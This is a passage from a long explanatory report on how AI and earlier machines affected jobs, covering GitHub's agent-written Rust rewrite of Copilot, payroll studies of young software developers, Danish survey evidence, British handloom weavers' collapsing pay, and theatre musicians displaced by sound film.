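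Makridis prefers the American Community Survey because it records freelancers' earnings. It would show the drop in income if an illustrator lost half their commissions, but it might miss an illustrator who left the trade. The study's data also end in 2024, so they don't show what happened to freelancers while creative industries were losing their latest 50,000 payroll jobs.

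## Software developers

Most software developers are employees, so payroll records cover them much better than they do illustrators or translators. Developers' AI tools are also among the fastest-improving. AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024, and by 2026 engineers were handing large parts of projects to AI agents.

### GitHub's rewrite of Copilot

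GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, sells an AI programming assistant called Copilot. In 2026 it rewrote the software that runs Copilot's agents, switching programming languages from TypeScript to Rust. The rewrite made the software several times faster in GitHub's own tests. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the project, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*.

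The work took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of code, mostly written by AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the AI use cost around $120,000 and that he spent roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

GitHub promoted its Rust rewrite of the Copilot runtime as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that the engineer's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programs use the new software. No human read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ reports in *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) that the team made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout.

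The estimate of the old cost is one engineer's judgement, and GitHub sells the tool that the project advertises. But even if the estimate were three times too high, the gain would still be very large.

That gain should not be generalised to all programming, because a rewrite suits AI agents unusually well. The old program already shows what the new one should do, and engineers can compare the two. Dozens of agents working in parallel moved about 535,000 lines of code in Bun, a popular set of tools for developers, to Rust in 11 days. According to Bun, its founder had spent a year writing the first version alone, and much of that year must have gone into working out what to build. Agents can also miss undocumented behaviour in the old program.

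### How many developers would such a gain leave?

Suppose the "whole team" meant five engineers for 18 months, or 90 months of work, and the new method took seven, including reviews. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, the old project would have cost $1.8 million. The new one costs $260,000, made up of $140,000 for engineers' time and $120,000 for AI use. The engineers' hours fall by 92 per cent but the total cost falls by only 86 per cent, because the client also pays for the AI.

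This changes the formula used earlier for book covers, in which the price fell in step with the hours. With an elasticity of demand e, the total work left for engineers is now

0.078 × 0.144^(−e)

With an elasticity of 1, that leaves engineers with 54 per cent of their old work, whereas the earlier formula left all of it. For engineers to have as much work as before, the elasticity has to reach about 1.32, at which point companies would order about 13 rewrites for every one they used to order.

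A thirteenfold increase in rewrites of this size may not be absurd, because companies used to order so few. Toub's article says such a rewrite was unaffordable before AI agents. If that is right, GitHub would never have hired a team to do it, and the project displaced nobody. Other developers kept adding features during the rewrite, according to a passage from Toub that Downie (2026) quotes in *Making the migration affordable*.

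Engineer's Codex lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that companies can now also fix long lists of small faults. A week of an engineer's time that used to fix one fault might now fix 10 or 20. This is the kind of demand that Dupuit described for cheap stone, and it is limited in the same way, because companies first fix the faults that customers mind most and each further week of work is worth less.

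The project also suggests that experienced developers benefit. A very experienced engineer directed the agents and judged their work, while the agents wrote the code. On an ordinary team, junior developers would have written much of it.

### The payroll study

The most detailed evidence on junior workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026 with data up to June. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. Their main sample is limited to full-time workers under 70 at firms with records for every month since January 2021, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people each month.

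They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff.

The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed group it grew by about 4 per cent.

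Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent, while in the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. The headline figure of 19 per cent comes from comparing these two changes. For every 1,000 young workers who had exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If employment had grown as it did in less exposed jobs, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall is 210, and

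210 / 1,100 = 0.19

So only 110 of the 210 missing jobs ever existed. The other 100 are growth that didn't happen.

The calculation assumes that, without AI, employment in exposed jobs would have grown as fast as in less exposed ones. But some young people who couldn't find work in an exposed occupation probably took a less exposed job, which would inflate growth there. In 2022, about 57 per cent of this age group's employment was in exposed jobs, so of every 1,000 young workers, 570 were in exposed jobs and 430 in less exposed ones. If 20 people for every 1,000 workers took less exposed jobs for this reason, growth in those jobs would have been about 5 per cent without them, and the shortfall would be 16 per cent instead of 19.

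Older workers showed no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

### Fewer hires, the same pay

Employers seem to have caused the gap by hiring fewer young people. Hiring rates for young workers diverged between highly exposed occupations and the least exposed ones. Workers across the sample have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and among young workers this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

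Employment in an age group can shrink quickly when companies hire fewer people, even if they dismiss no one. Suppose a company has 100 developers aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and the company hires 25 people aged 22 to replace them. If it starts hiring 20 a year, it will have 80 developers in this age group after four years. The people who lose out are young people who never get an offer, and like the illustrator whom a publisher never contacts, they may not know that AI was involved.

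Layoffs may matter more in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

The researchers used data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to test whether the type of AI use matters. Anthropic has Claude sort conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and collaborative use, where the user works with Claude or learns from it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations with a high share of automation. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with a fall of about 10 per cent, and the link weakened steadily with age. A high share of collaborative use had no clear link with young workers' employment, but went with slightly more jobs for workers over 40.

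One would expect this if AI substitutes for beginners and complements senior developers. But the categories fit programming poorly. In the same hour, a developer might paste in a faulty script and repeatedly ask Claude for help with the errors, which counts as automating, and ask Claude to check a database query, which counts as collaborating.

Base pay hardly changed with exposure. Autor and Thompson expected AI to lower junior programmers' pay while perhaps increasing their number, and so far the opposite has happened. Base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference shrank towards the end of the period. Companies may have stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average without giving anyone a rise. Employers also tend to avoid cutting salaries, so any devaluation of skills may take longer to show in pay.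 The data leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

### Developers by age

The study's appendix charts developers separately. The monthly tracker that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP, last updated in July 2026, shows the same pattern: since 2022, employment has fallen substantially for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for the next-youngest groups, and grown for the rest. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment among the youngest developers was almost 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak. The researchers have since changed how they match job titles to occupations, so that figure may not be comparable with the current charts.

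Employment of customer service representatives differed by age in much the same way. Age made little difference among stock clerks, who are less exposed to AI, and employment of home health aides grew fastest among the youngest workers.

The gap for exposed young workers as a whole is still growing, but no faster than before. Measured the same way, it rose from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent 11 months later, an increase of about 4 percentage points, compared with an average of 5 to 6 points a year before that. Coding agents improved greatly over those 11 months, so if AI is the main cause, employers have been slow to respond to the newest tools.

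Job advertisements should show a change in hiring sooner than payrolls do, but they have become harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. A recovery in developer job advertisements would therefore be weaker evidence of a recovery in hiring than it used to be. On freelance platforms, postings for software work had already fallen by 2023 relative to postings for work less exposed to generative AI.

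### Interest rates and the technology boom

The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing becomes more expensive, companies cut spending that takes years to pay off, which can include new software and training beginners. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested that the rate increases might explain the fall in young workers' employment.

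Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the fall in young workers' employment, using estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after accounting for interest rates.

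That reply is weaker for developers than it looks, because the estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't separate young workers from old. A more convincing reply is that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

Timing is a bigger problem for attributing the early part of the decline to AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firms. This controls for anything that affects all of a firm's hiring, such as the loss of cheap funding. The decline became significant only in 2024 in this comparison, and they concluded that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier losses.

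Even this result is less secure after the August revision. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that the within-firm estimates still point the same way but are now more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and a 2022 tax change stopped American companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. But the gap remains when technology is left out, which suggests that these were not the main causes. The estimated fall in the main sample is 19.3 points, compared with 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms.

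A test that removes developers from the data can show that the wider pattern isn't just a technology slump, but not why developers lost jobs. The boom, the tax change and higher interest rates could all have hit developers harder than other exposed workers, and the researchers attribute the steep fall in employment among young developers to several factors.

### A decline that started before ChatGPT

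Early in the pandemic, when much office work could continue from home, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, peaking in mid-2020. By November 2022 their relative employment had returned to its level of 2018 and 2019, and it has since fallen another 17 points.

A return to normal should have ended in 2022, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue, so something else, possibly AI, must have kept the decline going. But the relative fall averaged about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the average pace is no evidence that the release made a difference. A more gradual change that began earlier would fit the figures at least as well, unless whatever caused the earlier decline happened to fade as AI took over.

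Remote work is one possible explanation for the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. New employees learn less from colleagues they seldom meet, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler found that the link weakened greatly when they accounted for remote work. In the payroll data, accounting for it reduced the estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The two studies use different data, and nobody has fully explained why their results differ.

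Of all the factors the researchers tested, the share of graduates in each occupation changed the estimate most. Accounting for it cut the estimate by half, to about 9 points, which was only marginally significant. In the larger sample of firms, the estimate fell from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance.

Removing the effect of education may also remove much of the effect of AI, because graduates' jobs rely on knowledge from books and courses, which AI reproduces well. Alternatively, something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The data can't separate these explanations because more and less exposed occupations barely overlap in their share of graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

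Many developers are graduates, so the difference between graduate and non-graduate occupations matters especially for them. In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made relatively little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent have degrees, employment fell in the exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. The clearest sign of an AI effect is therefore outside the graduate jobs that dominate public debate.

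### Would a national count show the same?

In the ADP sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. The fall was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero.

The survey and payroll figures are close in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points respectively. Many developers work in these industries, so the payroll results are probably more reliable for them than for young workers in general. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

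The ADP sample also has few small firms, and the main analysis leaves out any company founded after January 2021. If young developers now join start-ups instead of large employers, that shift would look like job losses in the data. Results are similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, but it still includes few very small firms.

The size of the decline also depends on how missing job titles are handled. About 30 per cent of records have no title, and the researchers fill these in from the same worker's earlier or later records. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 12 per cent with this method and by 8 per cent without it. Later records can supply missing titles for 2022 but not for the final month, which may make growth look weaker than it was. Less exposed jobs are affected too, so the difference between more and less exposed jobs should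 be less distorted than the fall itself.

Interest rates and the technology slump seem the least able of these objections to explain the overall pattern, although both remain plausible for developers before 2024. The earlier trend and the role of education are still unresolved. The direction of the change looks fairly certain in office work, but 19 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the national change or of AI's effect.

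### Firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) compares American firms that adopt generative AI with those that don't, using online résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations.

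From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. As in the payroll study, the decline came mainly from hiring fewer juniors, and junior departures did not increase.

This comparison comes closer to measuring what AI does inside a company, but firms choose whether to adopt it. A company that advertises for AI specialists may already be planning to employ fewer juniors, or may have hired too many of them in 2021. The measure also misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT without a specialist's help. If these firms also hire fewer juniors, the comparison understates the effect.

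### The Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that generative AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers.

The study compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that left staff to decide. AI had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the results rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, roughly an hour in a 37-hour week, which would give employers little reason to change anyone's pay or hours.

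The Danish study has much better information about who used AI than the American studies do. But its evidence is strongest for people who already had jobs, a group the American studies also found to be safe. If a 23-year-old never gets a first job as a developer, that doesn't lower the recorded earnings of employed developers.

The American losses are also too small to show up in averages. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of jobs in the Stanford tracker's sample. If about 57 per cent of those jobs were exposed, an 11 per cent fall in the exposed jobs equals less than half of one per cent of all employment, and the full 19 per cent shortfall equals less than 1 per cent.

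In the within-firm comparison, the American decline became significant only in 2024, when the second Danish survey was under way. Chatbots of that time answered questions and suggested pieces of code, and saved an hour a week. The agents that rebuilt Copilot's software two years later did the work of several developers. A finding of no effect in 2024 is therefore good evidence about early chatbots but weak evidence about agents.

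Denmark may also differ from the United States. Its employers may have adopted AI differently, and they did not go through the same technology boom.

These results are consistent with two explanations. AI may so far have made employers somewhat less willing to hire beginners, while experienced staff keep their jobs, pay and most of their hours. Or remote work and a weak job market for graduates may explain much of the American decline, and AI has only added to it in the past two years. Repeating the Danish analysis with records of new hires from 2026 would do more to show which explanation is right than another year of American payroll totals.

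### Who will become the senior developers?

Junior developers learn by writing routine code, having a senior colleague correct it, and fixing what breaks. Employers pay for this training but used to get useful work in return. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may now be taking over the easily checked tasks that once justified hiring beginners.

The figures in this example are invented. A junior developer costs a company $100,000 in the first year and takes up $20,000 of senior colleagues' time, but does routine work that would otherwise cost $90,000. The company's net spending on training is

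100,000 + 20,000 − 90,000 = $30,000

If an agent can do the same routine work for $20,000, the junior's contribution is now worth only that much, and the net cost of employing them rises to $100,000. The company recovers this only if the junior later produces more than they earn and stays long enough. A competitor that hires them away after two years gets the benefit instead. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even if all of them will need senior developers in ten years.

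A junior developer who works with AI agents may contribute more than the routine coding that agents take over. AI can also explain unfamiliar code at any hour, so beginners may learn faster. That probably depends on how they use it, because someone who accepts working code without understanding it gets little practice at debugging.

The payroll data offer limited evidence that practice still matters. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring, even after the researchers accounted for education. If employers increasingly want people with this knowledge but hire fewer beginners, fewer workers will have it later. Game studios that stop hiring junior artists face the same problem.

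No shortage of senior developers has appeared yet, and none would be likely so soon. A 22-year-old who couldn't find a first job in 2023 would, if hired, have reached ten years' experience only in 2033. By then agents may do much of what senior developers do now, and companies will need fewer of them. If not, employers will have to pay more for the remaining experts or start training beginners again, which will take years. Neither outcome helps the people who couldn't find a first job in 2023, because by then they will be competing with younger graduates for junior jobs.

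## Handloom weavers in Britain, 1790s to 1850s

Many translators have kept their work but earn less for each word. Handloom weavers in the British cotton industry had a similar experience two centuries ago, but they ended up much worse off. They worked their looms by hand and foot, mostly at home, and merchants paid them by the piece. Between 1806 and 1820 their weekly pay fell by more than half while their number grew by 30 per cent.

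### Cheap yarn and the good years

Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Machines transformed spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. It took 2,000 hours with the machine that Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, and 300 with the powered versions of about 1795.

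Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but it still had to be woven by hand, so merchants competed for weavers. *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (Chapman, 1904) describes people knocking windows into barns and cart-houses to make room for more looms. The best-paid weavers made muslin, a light cotton cloth. Around 1793, some of them delivered their work wearing top boots and ruffled shirts, and a few came by coach.

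Spinning machines complemented the work of weavers. Few of the cotton spinners the machines displaced suffered lasting harm, because they could become weavers. Riots against spinning machines stopped after 1779.

Almost anyone could take up handloom weaving, because a loom cost little and plain weaving was quick to learn. So many farm labourers left the land that farmers had to raise wages to keep their workers, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history.

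Not every weaver benefited from the good years. In 1793, when power looms were still a failed experiment, Oldham's weavers of fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, could hardly buy necessities. Chapman suggests that fashion had moved to finer cloth, that people who failed at fine work fell back on coarse work, and that coarse weaving needed no special skill.

### Pay fell first

The best figures are those that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce. A shilling (s) was 12 old pence (d), and 20 shillings made a pound. Dashes mark missing figures.

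| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | All cotton factory workers | Handloom weavers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 90,000 | 20s |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 107,000 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 126,000 | 8s 3d |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 187,000 | 6s 3d (1830) |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 | – |
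| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 | – |

By 1831, handloom weavers' pay had fallen by more than two thirds from its 1806 level, even though the number of weavers had looked healthy in 1820 and still looked stable.

Weavers also worked longer as rates fell, so their daily pay fell further than their weekly pay. Some accounts put earnings in the good years at 40s for a four-day week, or 10s a day, whereas a weaver who earned 6s 3d in six days in 1830 made about a shilling a day. The 40s figure probably describes the better-paid weavers, so the average fall was smaller, but still very large.

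Weavers' costs did not fall as much as their pay. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52s a week in 1814 and 12s in 1833, a drop of 77 per cent. The money left for food and clothing after rent and loom repairs fell by 83 per cent.

Some of this evidence comes from parliamentary inquiries that the weavers had petitioned for, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

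The dates only partly fit Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the collapse was a result of automation. Britain had an estimated 14,150 power looms in 1820. According to an 1823 account reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook, a boy or girl of 14 or 15 could mind two of them and weave three and a half times as much as the best hand weaver. At that rate, Britain's power looms did the work of about 4,000 hand weavers in 1813 and about 25,000 in 1820, a tenth of the number then in the trade.

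A new machine can force down the price of cloth even if it makes only a small share of it, provided the machine is clearly cheaper to use than the old method. The power loom was not yet clearly cheaper in 1819, when John Kennedy wrote that it was still doubtful whether the labour it saved covered the cost of power and machinery.

Of the fall in weavers' weekly pay between 1806 and 1830, 85 per cent came before 1820. Much of that early loss probably came from overcrowding. Tens of thousands of people had joined a trade that was easy to enter, and when rates fell, they made up the difference by putting even more cloth on the market. The power loom then stopped pay from recovering and, from the 1820s, destroyed the trade.

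### Why the weavers stayed

By 1820 a cotton factory worker earned 10s 4d a week, a quarter more than a handloom weaver, and the gap kept growing. The historian David Landes attributed the weavers' refusal to move to the factories to obstinacy and a love of independence.

A weaver at home chose when to work, and the whole family shared the job. Small children wound thread onto bobbins, older ones watched for faults, and the wife wove between household tasks. E. P. Thompson wrote in *The Making of the English Working Class* that "work did not prevent conversation or singing". A weaver who entered a factory gave up this independence and became a servant. Weaving had also once given men a chance to advance. Radcliffe recalled in *On Power Looms* in 1828 that, in the trade's better days, a careful young man could save enough from his earnings to set up as a manufacturer.

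But independence can't be the main reason, because most weavers had nowhere to go. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, enough for a fifth of the 184,000 people weaving by hand in 1806. Factory owners preferred women and children for power looms because they were cheaper and easier to control. No other industry near the weavers was booming, and the enclosure of common land had made it harder to go back to farming.

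Poor relief may also have kept people in handloom weaving. Many weavers in east Lancashire depended on the parish to top up their wages even in fairly good years, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*.

Weavers left the trade once factories expanded. Their number fell by 44 per cent between 1831 and 1839. Retirement would have removed only about a fifth of them in those eight years, assuming 40-year careers and no new entrants, so the speed of the fall suggests that many found other work. Thompson argued that the trade disappeared because weavers died, many of them early, and no one replaced them, but nobody has gathered enough data on early deaths to test this claim properly.

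### How low pay held back the machine

Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in the 1780s and lost a fortune trying to make it profitable. Workers had to stop it often to dress the warp (coat the lengthwise threads so that they didn't fray), so each loom needed its own weaver. In 1803 and 1804, Thomas Johnson, a mechanic working for William Radcliffe, removed the need for these stops by developing a way to dress the threads before they went onto the loom. The loom still kept running when a thread broke, which spoiled the cloth.

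The machine also had to compete with people who worked for less every year. Suppose a factory pays a girl f shillings a week to mind two power looms, and spends k shillings a week on the looms, the building and the power. If she weaves m times as much as a hand weaver, the factory saves money only if

(f + k) / m < h

where h is a hand weaver's weekly pay. Take m as 3.5, from the 1823 account, and invent the costs: 7s for the girl and 17s 6d for everything else. The factory then pays 7s for the amount of cloth that a hand weaver makes in a week. It would have saved 13s on that cloth at the hand wages of 1806 but only 1s 3d at those of 1820. At the wages of 1830 it would have lost 9d.

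The looms improved as hand wages fell. Landes estimated that by the mid-1820s a power loom worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom, a much larger advantage than the 1823 account implies. Hand weavers therefore had to accept ever lower wages to compete, and for some cloth they did. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that at the time of a government inquiry around 1840, wages for certain goods were so low that machinery was unprofitable.

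Hand looms also suited small orders and patterns that changed with fashion, and in 1840 it was doubtful whether any machine could ever make such cloth economically. They cost a manufacturer nothing when trade was slack, whereas a shed full of power looms had to run constantly to earn back its cost. According to the local history site Cottontown, Blackburn manufacturers who had installed power looms still gave work to hand weavers, but laid them off first in bad times.

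Some manufacturers also employed weavers on hand looms in their own sheds, and these weavers had little to complain of in 1840. They used the same looms as the weavers at home, so competition from the power loom can't be the only reason home weavers were so poor.

### What weavers and Luddites asked for

In 1808 the weavers tried to get Parliament to set a minimum wage. Many employers supported this because small firms kept undercutting them by paying lower wages. Parliament refused, but John Fielden, an employer and member of Parliament, was still pressing for one in 1835.

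A minimum wage in 1808 might have protected weavers for ten years or more, because few factories then had a power loom that worked well, although merchants might have ordered less cloth. In 1835 it would have made power looms more attractive and probably ended hand weaving sooner.

After petitions and strikes had failed, weavers in east Lancashire broke power looms for four days in April 1826. They earned 5s to 8s a week when they had work, and between half and three quarters of them had too little work or none. A financial crisis had caused a deep slump a few months earlier, so the power loom was not the only reason for their hunger. The Open University account interprets the attacks as an appeal to the government for help, since the weavers tried not to harm people or damage other property.

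Most of the original Luddites, who were active mainly between 1811 and 1816, worked in textile trades other than handloom weaving, though people often call any machine-breaker a Luddite. In and around Nottinghamshire, they were framework knitters, who made stockings on a type of machine that their trade had used for two centuries. They wanted employers to pay the customary rates, stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and stop selling shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of knitted cloth. These complaints were more about their skills being devalued than about losing their work to machines. In Yorkshire, the Luddites were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth and wanted to keep out machines that did it for them. There were also some attacks on power-loom mills in Lancashire in 1812.

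### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of his main book.

The MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) says that David Ricardo came to accept that machinery could harm workers after seeing the weavers' wages collapse. Acemoglu and Johnson, whose research it summarises, think only that the weavers' distress likely influenced him, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poverty from 1819. They point out that nobody has found the moment when he was persuaded. The economist John Barton had put the same argument to him in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it.

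Acemoglu and Johnson explain how machinery can raise output per worker and still hurt workers. Employers hire according to how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. A factory that automates almost everything has very high output per worker, but one more worker may add almost nothing. Wages rise reliably only if technology also creates new tasks for people, as railways and heavy industry did later in the century.

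Workers also need the power to claim a share. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Factory owners, however, agreed among themselves not to hire anyone who had left another local employer.

Wages in the cotton industry fit this account. The average weekly wage, weighted by the number of workers, fell from 200d in 1806 to 108d in 1820, while productivity rose sharply. Factory workers' pay hardly changed over the same period, going from 121d to 124d, but their real wages fell by about a tenth and then rose little until about 1850.

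### The argument over wages

Historians agree that handloom weavers' pay collapsed, but disagree on how British workers in general fared. Their estimates of the growth in real wages (wages adjusted for prices) between 1815 and 1851 range from Charles Feinstein's 21 per cent to Gregory Clark's 51 per cent, with Robert Allen's at 25 per cent.

Clark, Feinstein and Allen disagree mostly about prices, since their figures for money wages are very similar. In 2005 Clark put bread and flour at 18.5 per cent of a working family's budget, while Feinstein put them at about 30 per cent. Allen objected that Clark had relied partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Clark later raised the share to about 30 per cent, but a dispute over the price of bread itself remains. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, which also suits their argument better.

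Real wages began to rise in the 1810s on Clark's figures, but not until the mid-to-late 1820s on the other two. There is wide agreement that they grew steadily from the mid-to-late 1830s. By then a weaver who had started work at 15 in 1800 was about 50. Wars, bad harvests and rapid population growth also held down living standards in these years, so the delay can't be blamed entirely on machinery.

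### More cloth and more factory weavers

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives a more hopeful account of the power loom. During the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weavers grew because demand for cloth was still elastic.

If weaving cloth takes 98 per cent less labour, sales have to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers in work. They could grow that much because many people in 1810 owned very few clothes. In American data reported by Bessen (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold over the century while output per worker in the industry rose nearly thirtyfold, which implies more than three times as much work.

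As with steel and cars, demand for cloth responded less to lower prices as buyers' needs were met. Bessen puts the elasticity of American demand for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. The American industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of the later loss.

Factory jobs alone, however, make the outcome for weavers look better than it was. Factory weaving started from almost nothing, so it was bound to grow if the power loom succeeded at all. Wood's figures for Britain also include the hand weavers it replaced. Factory workers and hand weavers together numbered 427,000 in 1831, 371,000 in 1850 and 455,000 in 1862. Between 1831 and 1850, then, new factory jobs in cotton did not make up for the lost handloom work, even though demand for cloth was growing fast.

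The new jobs also required different skills. The first power looms took over the basic motions of weaving, such as throwing the shuttle to carry thread across the loom. Workers had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and notice faults before they ruined the cloth. A beginner might keep a loom running only 20 per cent of the time, Bessen (2008) notes in *More Machines or Better Machines?*. By 1902 an American weaver ran seven or eight looms and made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a hand weaver had a century earlier, partly because weavers had learned to run the machines better.

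Such skill was valuable, yet factory wages stagnated for decades before they rose sharply. Bessen thinks employers had no reason to bid for experienced workers until machines and training became standardised, because skills learned in one mill were of little use in another. Acemoglu and Johnson would attribute the rise to unions, the vote and new tasks. All of these changed over roughly the same period, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The owners' agreement not to hire one another's workers would have held down wages under either explanation.

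Workers who stayed in cotton factories eventually did well. Wood found that no industry had a larger proportionate rise in wages from 1850, according to The Spectator's *Wages in the Cotton Trade* (1910). Women shared in this because cotton weaving was one of the few jobs that paid them the same as men.

The gains went mostly to people other than the weavers who had lost. A weaver's daughter might earn factory wages while her father stayed at his loom, and cheap cotton clothed millions of people who had never woven. Factory wages began their long rise only around 1850, when a weaver who had started at 15 in 1800 was 65.

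## Theatre musicians, telephone operators and typesetters

Handloom weaving declined over decades, and pay collapsed long before most of the jobs disappeared. In the twentieth century, machines replaced some workers much faster. American theatres cut about half of their musicians in two years. Automatic dialling could eliminate most of a city's junior telephone operator jobs overnight, but it took almost 60 years to reach the whole country. Newspaper typesetters kept their craft when one machine made them faster, but the next machine made them unnecessary. In New York, an agreement protected typesetters who already had jobs.

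### Musicians and sound film

Cinemas used to hire musicians to accompany silent films. A cinema that showed only films employed one to seven musicians. Theatres that combined films with vaudeville (live variety acts) employed up to 40, and the grandest had orchestras of 50 to 75.

Sound film let a studio record an orchestra once and play the recording in thousands of cinemas. Cinemas that showed only films no longer needed musicians, however many tickets they sold. The musicians' case is probably the closest precedent for a client generating a picture instead of commissioning one.

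American cinemas adopted sound quickly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), the United States had 140 sound-film machines in August 1927, a year after the first sound picture. By January 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas had sound.

The best national count of the lost jobs comes from a 2 per cent tax that the American Federation of Musicians, the main union, collected on its working members' income for a defence fund. In the financial year 1928–29, 19,780 theatre musicians paid it. The number fell to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after, a total loss of 9,985, or just over half. In New York City, theatre jobs for musicians fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

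These figures don't show how many musicians cinemas employed before sound films. They cover every kind of theatre, and they start when more than a thousand cinemas already had sound equipment, so they leave out the earliest losses. They also count people who paid the tax, so a pianist who worked for one month counts as much as one who worked all year. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) puts the share of musicians out of work by the end of 1931 at more than 80 per cent, far higher than the tax records suggest.

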